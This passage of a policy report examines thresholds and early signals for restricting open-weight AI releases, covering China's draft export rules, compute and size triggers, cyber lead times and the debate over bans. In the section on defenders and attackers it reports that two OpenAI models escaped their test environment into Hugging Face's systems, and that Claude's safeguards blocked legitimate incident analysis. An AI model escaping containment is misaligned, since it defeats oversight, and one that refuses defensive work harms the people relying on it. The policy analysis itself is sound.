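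Registration gives Beijing dated advance notice of open-weight releases, which no other government has. It is not a licence and doesn't show whether a model is dangerous, but officials could use the notice to arrange a test. Other governments hear of a registration only if the company or Chinese media publicise it, so they gain little warning.

The episode also gives some idea of how long a government takes to respond. The ministries began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026, according to Yuyuan Tantian, and took comments until November 15. That is at least four and a half months without a final rule. As of October 28, Token Runner had found neither an amended draft nor a final catalogue. UK AISI estimated the gap in cyber skills at four to seven months, so a government that started drafting only after a worrying test of a closed model could easily finish too late.

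The registration duty, by contrast, applied immediately because trade law already let the ministries impose it. Once the catalogue is in force, Beijing could presumably end automatic licensing for one kind of model much faster than another government could build a licensing system from scratch. That speed may matter more for open weights than the numbers in the draft.

### Training compute as a trigger

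Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, is available very early. The developer has to plan it before training starts, months before anyone can test the finished model. A common approximation is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The factor of six covers roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four to work out how the parameter should change.

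LongCat-2.0, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Meituan released in June 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token, according to Kuai Keji (快科技), in *全国产算力跑通！零NVIDIA含量* (2026). Many large models have this design, called a mixture of experts, because it saves computation. Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 35 trillion tokens, as Shuzhi Qianxian (数智前线) reported in *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026). The formula gives

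6 × (48 × 10^9) × (35 × 10^12) ≈ 10^25 operations,

a tenth of China's draft threshold.

A threshold of 10^26 operations would also miss much stronger models. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If a developer can reach the frontier below the threshold, open-weight developers who follow some months later can probably stay below it too. Epoch AI estimated that training DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 10^25 operations, the same as the figure for LongCat-2.0.

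A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training methods improve. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028, so a threshold of 10^26 would cover the first model but miss an equally capable one two years later. The government could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover more models that are large for their purpose and not dangerous.

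Outsiders cannot easily check how much compute was used to train a model. Kaplan said public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. A government would need the developer's own records and clear rules on what to count. Otherwise, a developer could report only the final training run, or leave out the compute behind a stronger model whose answers it used as training data. Either omission could keep a model below the threshold without making it less capable.

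Training compute is still a reasonable way to decide which models to look at first, because a very large training run is a sign that a capable model is coming. But it does not reliably show which weights are too dangerous to publish, and low compute is particularly weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Parameter count

A developer chooses the number of parameters when it designs a model, so this number is also known before training. It is harder to misreport than compute because anyone with the weights can count the parameters. But a developer can easily design a model to stay just under a limit.

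The size and compute thresholds also cover different models. A model that used all of its 480 billion parameters for every token would have required about 10^26 operations to train on LongCat-2.0's data. It would have met the compute threshold with less than a quarter of the parameters in the size threshold. Mixture-of-experts models can meet the size threshold with comparatively little computation.

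| Open-weight model | Parameters | Training operations | Thresholds it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | – | Size, and possibly others |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | About 10^25 | Rank, according to Rong |
| LongCat-2.0 | 1.6 trillion | About 10^25 | Neither size nor compute |

Parameter count is a weak guide to danger. A size threshold would have treated GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 alike, although GLM-5.3 is far better at building exploits. A specialised biology model with 500 million parameters would be 4,000 times smaller than China's limit, but could still be more relevant to a biological weapon than a large chatbot.

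A high size limit also tends to restrict the models that the fewest people can run, such as Kimi K3. A smaller model with the same hacking skills would fall below the limit, even though it would be useful to many more people.

According to NTIA, the 2023 US definition of a dual-use foundation model covered only models that had at least tens of billions of parameters and also met other criteria. China's draft can cover a model based on its size alone.

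### Rank on public evaluations

The top-ten condition is closer to measuring what a model can do, and it adjusts automatically as models improve. But nobody knows for certain whether a model meets it until export, which for open weights is the day of publication. A developer can estimate the rank from its own tests, though independent evaluators may not get access in time to do the same.

A model's rank can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose a Chinese model is ninth in the world in October, and two American companies release stronger closed models in November. The Chinese model is now eleventh, so the rank condition no longer applies to it, but it is just as useful to an attacker as before.

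The ranking as described counts closed models too, so ten closed models could outrank an open-weight model that was still the most dangerous one anyone could download. Using the ranking this way would be sensible if the newer models had open weights, because publishing the older one would then add little risk. A ranking of only open-weight models on a test of one hazardous skill would be much more informative about marginal risk than a general ranking of all models.

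A model can be much less dangerous than its general rank suggests. Rong places DeepSeek V4 Pro in the global top ten, for example, but in CAISI's tests it was much weaker at hacking than at published science questions. Tuning a model to public tests can also raise its rank without making it more capable of harm.

Chinese developers now benefit from ranking high, since it attracts customers and an automatic licence adds little burden. If Beijing made licences hard to get, some developers would have a reason to score badly. They could submit a weaker version to public evaluations, stay out of them altogether, or wait for competitors to push them out of the top ten. Officials could limit this by running their own tests on the final weights, but then they would not need the public ranking.

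The spokesperson promised that the ministries would remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced. That rule is natural for protecting a technological lead but less suitable for preventing misuse, because a model behind the frontier may still be able to break into a poorly defended company.

### Separate entries for cyber tools

The cyberattack entries are much closer to a threshold based on danger. The draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to help find software vulnerabilities. The spokesperson told CCTV News that the malicious-code technology could help attack critical infrastructure, military systems and core government systems, and would threaten everyone's security if non-state groups obtained it.

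Treating the two skills differently is reasonable because defenders need to find flaws to fix them, while generating malicious code is much more useful to attackers than to defenders.

The prohibition is difficult to apply to general-purpose models. GLM-5.3, for example, can write exploits but is also an ordinary coding assistant. If officials prohibit any model that can produce malicious code, they would have to block most strong coding models, which would contradict the policy of encouraging open source. If they prohibit only purpose-built tools, they might ban an attack program like ARTEX, which attackers used against South Korean banks, but not the DeepSeek model that powered it.

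Officials could avoid both extremes by naming a test of how well a model builds exploits and a score above which the restriction would cover a general-purpose model. They would have to run the test before the weights are published, with the model's refusals removed. A developer could respond by taking cyber material out of the training data, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the test would have to include some retraining.

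The account Yuyuan Tantian defends the draft as a whole with an argument that also supports this approach. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but checking its risks does not require training it again, so research institutes and government departments can test models themselves. If testing is that accessible, officials have less need to rely on compute and size, which are clear criteria but weak indicators of risk.

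The account's other argument is that fixed numbers save companies from guessing what regulators want and let officials concentrate on a few cases. A test score could do the same but would need more upkeep, since testers have to replace a benchmark once most models do well on it.

### Decisions that the US leaves to developers

In the United States, NTIA's grid is still only an illustration. Hess reported that the voluntary federal review of new frontier models, where the grid might naturally have been applied, excludes open-weight models. An American developer that wants a government judgement before publishing weights would have to get one another way.

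A review of closed models should still give early warning about open ones, which is a possible defence of the exclusion. But such a review cannot show what a particular set of weights can do after retraining, or how much those weights add beyond the models people can already download. The review is also voluntary, so a bad result would not by itself stop a release.

The decision to publish a model's weights therefore rests with the developer, and pre-release findings can stop a release as well as clear it. OpenAI tested gpt-oss before deciding whether to publish it, and then released it. In 2026 Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama models for years, found a Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release and withheld its weights.

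A developer's own finding comes early enough to stop a release, but the developer also chooses the threshold for acting on it. A company may have commercial reasons to keep a strong model closed, so outsiders can't easily tell how much a safety finding influenced the decision. If it has commercial reasons to publish the next model, it could set a more lenient threshold.

Meta's finding also applied only to Meta's weights. Another developer with an equally capable model could set a different threshold, or run no test, and publish its weights.

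## How early each signal arrives, and what a wrong call costs

A threshold can stop a release only if officials get the evidence in time to act. Tests of closed models have given several months' notice of the cyberattack skills that open-weight models would later have. Most other signals came after the release of the model they concerned. But the early signals are less certain, so a government has to weigh the harm of a needless restriction against the harm of missing a dangerous release.

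### One cyber capability, from closed release to misuse

Anthropic released the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025. UK AISI later found that two open-weight models roughly matched it, DeepSeek V4 Pro on short cyber tasks and GLM-5.2 in simulated attacks on whole networks. DeepSeek released V4 on April 24, 2026 (Gordon, 2026, *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*), and Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on June 16. The gap was therefore 151 days for short tasks and 204 days for the longer network attacks.

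Officials could have made a rough forecast from the start. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published the same month Opus 4.5 came out, put open-weight models less than a year behind closed ones. UK AISI's internal tests of 2025 models found a gap of 6 to 10 months in cyber capabilities, which suggested that an open-weight model would match Opus 4.5 between late May and late September 2026. GLM-5.2 arrived within that range, and V4 Pro a month before it began.

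On June 4, 2026, Andrew Strait, a senior UK AISI official, said publicly that open models might be only five to seven months behind frontier models (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). GLM-5.2's weights came out 12 days later.

The table gives the number of days from each event to each of the two open-weight releases. A negative number means the event came after the release.

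| Date | Event | Days before V4 Pro | Days before GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 24, 2025 | Anthropic releases Opus 4.5 | 151 | 204 |
| April 24, 2026 | DeepSeek releases V4 Pro | 0 | 53 |
| May 1 | CAISI puts V4 Pro about eight months behind overall | −7 | 46 |
| June 4 | UK AISI official estimates a gap of five to seven months | −41 | 12 |
| June 8 | First dated session of attackers using V4 Pro against governments | −45 | 8 |
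| June 16 | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2 | −53 | 0 |
| July 8 | CAISI completes its assessment of GLM-5.2 | −75 | −22 |
| Mid-July | Hunt.io reports the attacks that used V4 Pro | About −80 | About −30 |
| Second half of July | UK AISI publishes its comparison with Opus 4.5 | −83 or later | −30 or later |

Suppose a government had treated the release of Opus 4.5 as a usable signal. If it took one month to respond, it could have had a restriction in force before the open-weight releases of both V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. If it took six months, the restriction would have come a month after V4 Pro but three weeks before GLM-5.2. If it took twelve months, the restriction would have come after both. If testers had needed one more month to produce a convincing result, a six-month response would have been too late for GLM-5.2 as well.

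This example is only about timing. Anthropic sold Opus 4.5 as an ordinary commercial model, and its cyber skills were not obviously a reason to keep the weights of similarly capable models private. Both open-weight developers are Chinese, so an American or British restriction would not have applied to them.

Cyber benchmark results from Z.ai would have been a more direct signal about GLM-5.2, but CAISI noted that the company published none. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai published cyber scores two weeks before it released the weights.

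Some evidence of misuse is hard to place on a timeline. Deccan Chronicle's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (August 25, 2026) reported a finding by the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 that state-affiliated Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for mundane tasks and for developing malicious software. The researchers could not always identify the model, so nobody can calculate a lead time for a particular release. The groups might also have increased their attacks for reasons unrelated to AI.

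A signal that came too late for V4 Pro could still give early warning of a stronger model. Strait also warned that open models could soon match the cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview. That warning came 85 days before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, which was enough time for a response that takes one month, but not for one that takes six.

### The same exercise for biology

Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 when it released the model on May 22, 2025, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. Nobody has established when an open-weight model reached the same level in biology.

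DeepSeek updated its open-weight R1 model six days after Anthropic released Opus 4. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, note that the updated R1 outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. They acknowledge that these benchmarks do not match Anthropic's measures of risk, so six days is not a credible estimate of how far open-weight models lag in biology.

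The safety non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Those closed models are much newer than Opus 4, so an open-weight model had presumably matched Opus 4 by June 16, 2026, 390 days after Opus 4's release. A range from 6 to 390 days is too wide to plan a restriction around.

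Active Site published its laboratory trial of novices 272 days after Opus 4 came out. That was four months before GLM-5.2, but an earlier open-weight model may have matched Opus 4 well before the trial was published. The incident record does little to narrow the range. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety.

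### The signals compared

How useful a lead time is depends on what the government has to do in that time. An order to a single company under an existing power might take a month or less. The June 2026 order against Anthropic took effect the day it was issued. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A similar order could stop a publisher from releasing its weights if it still had the only copies.

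Six months is a reasonable guess for how long new rules under an existing law take, based on the time China's ministries have spent on their export catalogue. New legislation can easily take more than a year, as the UK's offence covering abuse-image generators did.

The lead times below are for cyberattacks unless the row concerns biology. They are based on the assumption that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to eight months.

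| Signal | Typical lead time | Main source of error | Response times that fit | Usable action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend in closed-model tests | A year or more, very uncertain | The trend speeds up or slows down | 1 and 6 months, perhaps 12 | Draft legal powers and fund defences |
| Test of a new closed model | 4 to 8 months | Weak elicitation, or an open model with different strengths | 1 month, sometimes 6 | Prepare a restriction and warn defenders |
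| Past capability gaps | No warning alone, but they help date the next match | Few past cases | – | Set a deadline for the response |
| Developer's test of its own open weights | As long as the developer is willing to wait | Commercial interest and limited retraining | Depends on the developer | Delay or withhold the weights |
| Government test of a hosted model | 4 days for Kimi K3 | Testers cannot retrain the model | None | Warn defenders or ask for a delay |
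| Government test of published weights | −1 to −4 weeks in 2026 | Tests of the model as released miss what retraining adds | None for that model | Set a baseline for the next release |
| Biology planning trial, published with a closed model | 4 to 8 months if the cyber gap applies | Small groups, and good plans may still fail | 1 month, sometimes 6 | Order further tests |
| Independent biology trial | −6 to −1 months if the cyber gap applies | Few successes and outdated models | None for that level | Judge how much test scores matter |
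| Misuse report | −8 to −1 months | Most cases stay unknown | None for that model | Fix weaknesses and prepare for stronger models |

Trend data is the only signal that might give a government twelve months' warning, but it is also the least reliable. A government can still start part of its response before the evidence is strong. If a restriction takes nine months to draft and three to put into force, officials who have already drafted it in response to trend data would need only three more months once a closed model shows the dangerous skill. The usual four to eight months' warning would then be enough.

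### What the two kinds of error cost

A government can restrict a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. Let *p* be the probability that publishing the weights would cause serious harm, *L* the loss if the government misses the danger, and *C* the cost of a needless restriction. The expected loss from doing nothing is *pL*. The expected loss from restricting the model is (1 − *p*)*C*. Restricting it is better when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

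*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

For example, if a missed danger does 100 units of harm and a needless ban does 25, a ban makes sense when *p* is above 20%. All the numbers in this calculation are invented.

Officials who see a worrying test result still have to estimate *p*, which can be much lower than the test's accuracy suggests. Suppose 5 of every 100 new open-weight models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 20% of the harmless ones. For every 100 models, it flags an average of 4.5 dangerous ones and 19 harmless ones, so a flagged model has a 19% chance of being dangerous (4.5 ÷ 23.5).

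| Dangerous models per 100 | Harmless models that the test flags | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 19% |
| 5 | 5% | 49% |
| 1 | 20% | 4% |

Reducing the false alarm rate from 20% to 5% would raise *p* from just below the 20% threshold for a ban to well above it. If dangerous models were rarer, the same positive result would be much weaker evidence.

A developer's marketing can cause false alarms too. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On its private software test, CAISI found GLM-5.2 much weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

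A short delay needs less evidence than a ban because officials can use the time to test again. Suppose *p* is 19% after a first test. A delay causes a loss of 2 units, and a second test flags 90% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones. The government bans the model if the second test flags it and allows publication otherwise.

| Decision after the first test | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Allow publication now | 19.1 |
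| Ban now | 20.2 |
| Delay, test again, then decide | 4.9 |

Of the 4.9 units, 2 come from the delay, about 1 from the chance of banning a harmless model, and about 1.9 from the chance of letting a dangerous one through. With these numbers, a delay is better than immediate publication once *p* is above about 4%, while a ban is better than immediate publication only above 20%. Above about 64%, banning the model immediately is better than waiting for a second test.

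This advantage depends on whether the second test is good and has different weaknesses from the first. If a model hides an ability in both tests, or both sets of testers do too little retraining, the delay holds up the release and officials learn little from it. The delay also becomes a ban if officials keep renewing it.

Even a reversible restriction can do lasting damage. After the June order against Anthropic, Fortune (2026) argued that the damage could not be undone, because customers had learned that relying on American frontier models for anything essential might be unwise. More American companies began talking about open models as a result. But that order cut off services people were already using. A delay before publication would not interrupt existing work, so it would probably do less damage. In the invented example, a delay remains the best choice until the damage it does reaches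 about 16 units.

The basic formula assumes that a restriction prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only a fraction *e*, because a foreign developer may publish a similar model anyway, the condition becomes

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *eL*).

If a ban prevents only a fifth of the harm, the threshold for a ban in the example rises from 20% to 56%. Better tests of the model would not fix this, so the government would have to get other publishers to cooperate or find a response that works without them.

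### When signals clash

Conflicting results sometimes come from different comparisons. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, close to the 14% for Mythos. It also reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multistage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment.

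GLM-5.3 could easily be close to a closed model from the spring and far behind a newer one. CAISI's estimate that it trailed leading American systems by about four months fits both results. Irregular's most relevant finding for deciding whether to publish the weights was that no openly available model had done better than GLM-5.3 in its tests.

Models that score high on biology tests can also make little or no measurable difference in a laboratory trial, as happened in Active Site's. Officials should respond to such a result by lowering their estimate of how much models of that age help novices, but they should not assume that the test scores are meaningless for newer models or trained people.

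Flat attack figures are only weak evidence that a model is harmless if they would also be likely with a dangerous one. In another invented case, officials think there is a 50% chance that newly published weights are dangerous. Attackers need time to adopt a new model, so the chance of flat figures over the first three months is 80% if the weights are dangerous and 95% if they are harmless. Three flat months would lower the officials' estimate only from 50% to 46%. Over a year, the chance of flat figures might fall to 30% if the weights are dangerous and stay at 95% if they are harmless, so a flat year would lower the estimate to 24%. By then, the result could help only with later releases.

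The opposite conflict occurs when a model looks unimpressive in tests but attackers find it very useful. TeamT5 linked the increase in Chinese attacks partly to hackers handing routine work to AI, and experienced hackers do not need the strongest model for that. Cost may matter more to them than capability. On short tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI calculated that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. Tests of the hardest attack a model can complete would miss the effect of making ordinary attacks about 45 times cheaper. If incidents rise while scores stay low, testers should check whether attackers are using the model for cheap routine work before concluding that it contributed little to the increase.

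### The dispute over how much evidence is enough

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 in July 2026 led to a public argument about restricting open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, a group of technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter against restrictions. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories to the letter, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a response on July 27.

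In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei opposed a general ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wanted mandatory testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He argued that the results should settle whether open models add risk and whether developers can reduce it. He wanted early testing partly because nobody can withdraw weights after release.

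Özcan and colleagues put more of the burden of proof on developers, who they think should open a model only when they have credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. They warn that waiting for clear harm "could be a costly mistake". They would keep most models open. For a frontier model above a danger threshold, they suggest letting only credentialed researchers download the weights, as some medical databases do with sensitive records. Other researchers could use the model in a controlled environment without downloading the weights. In a separate article, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel argue that without better standards, each new open-weight release is an uncontrolled experiment on the public.

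The companies behind the July letter accepted that publishers lose control of released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they opposed "premature restrictions" and wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If they meant harms that have already happened, the evidence will always come too late to restrict the first dangerous model. If they would accept a convincing demonstration in a test, their position is much closer to Amodei's than the public argument suggested. This second interpretation is plausible because they also favoured rigorous evaluation.

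People who want stronger evidence can reply that a test result may greatly overstate marginal risk. When UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 could complete a simulated attack on a company network, four publicly released closed models had already done the same. An attacker who could use one of those would gain less from Kimi K3's weights. But the two institutes had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards for their tests, which ordinary customers cannot do. How much risk Kimi K3 added therefore depends on how well those safeguards stop real attackers.

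#### Defenders and attackers

The signatories argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives an example from July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Claude models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because they didn't distinguish analysing an exploit from launching one. Hugging Face then used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which helped it work out what had happened.

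This is good evidence that overly strict safeguards can hurt defenders and that restricting open weights can weaken security. A closed developer could meet some of the same need by giving vetted security teams a version with fewer filters. But a team responding to an incident may not have time to apply for access, and a small organisation may not qualify.

Amodei thought wide access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, especially in biology. He worried that capable models might let people quickly weaponise a virus, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. The Hugging Face case does not remove that concern, because a company can repair a computer system far faster than a country can vaccinate its population.

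The threshold for a ban also depends on the size of the possible loss. In the invented example, if the loss from a missed danger were 10,000 units instead of 100, the threshold would fall from 20% to about 0.25%. A cautious official could then justify banning almost any model with some biology skill. People who want proof of marginal risk are right to object to a rule that loose, but officials could not reasonably wait for proof when the possible harm is that large.

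#### Foreign releases and lost benefits

Brookings argued that penalising open-weight models in the United States would let other countries take the lead in developing them, and pointed out that people around the world will use the best models available wherever they come from. The 2026 timeline supports part of this argument. Chinese companies published V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so a rule that applied only to American developers would not have stopped those releases.

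More publishers also mean more chances for one of them to make a mistake. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous weights, and each independently has an 80% chance of withholding them. The chance that all five do so is 33% (0.8^5). Özcan and colleagues also note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open.

Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's participation. He thought limited cooperation on biological weapons might be possible because China would benefit too. Some Chinese developers have taken precautions. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights, and Moonshot later removed cyber material from a model's training. But these decisions were voluntary and concerned cyberattacks, so they are weak evidence that Beijing would accept foreign testing or binding limits.

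Amodei also wanted tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China and action against large-scale copying of American models' outputs. If these measures slowed Chinese developers, they would widen the capability gap and give governments more warning. They would also make it harder for Chinese companies to build harmless models.

Restrictions could also seriously hamper researchers and smaller companies. The letter's signatories wanted startups, universities and public institutions to be able to build on advanced models without training their own or depending on one supplier. Amodei would exempt less capable models from testing, which would protect most small developers. But any restriction would still apply to the strongest open-weight models, which are often the most useful for research.

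Both sides have commercial interests in the answer. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and several signatories sell the chips and cloud services used to run open ones. Their positions also vary with the model. OpenAI signed the letter, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 on August 17 by warning about open-weight models with near-frontier cyber skills.

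For cyberattacks, the evidence on both sides supports a short delay before publication more than a long ban. Defenders can use the extra time to fix flaws, and foreign developers may soon publish similar models anyway. For biological weapons, the possible loss is larger and defences take longer to develop, so the case for acting at a lower probability of harm is stronger.

### Preparing when no signal comes in time

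Defences are useful whether an attacker has an open-weight model, a closed one or none. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to meet basic security standards and to use AI in their defence. A company can start on the basics before a dangerous model appears. A company with access to the best closed models can also use them to find and fix its own security flaws in the four to eight months before open-weight models catch up.

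Biological defences need a much earlier start. If a vaccine or other countermeasure takes years to develop and distribute, a test result that arrives eight months before the weights are released comes far too late to start work on one. Governments would have to pay for disease surveillance, countermeasures and controls on hazardous materials before any model had clearly crossed a threshold.

Both sides of the dispute have reasons to support such spending. The Centre for Future Generations wants investment in safety and public preparedness to accompany investment in open models. The signatories of the July letter want better tools for defenders. Good defences also reduce the loss from a mistake. If they halved the loss in the invented example from 100 units to 50, the threshold for a ban would rise from 20% to 33%, and the government could leave more models open.
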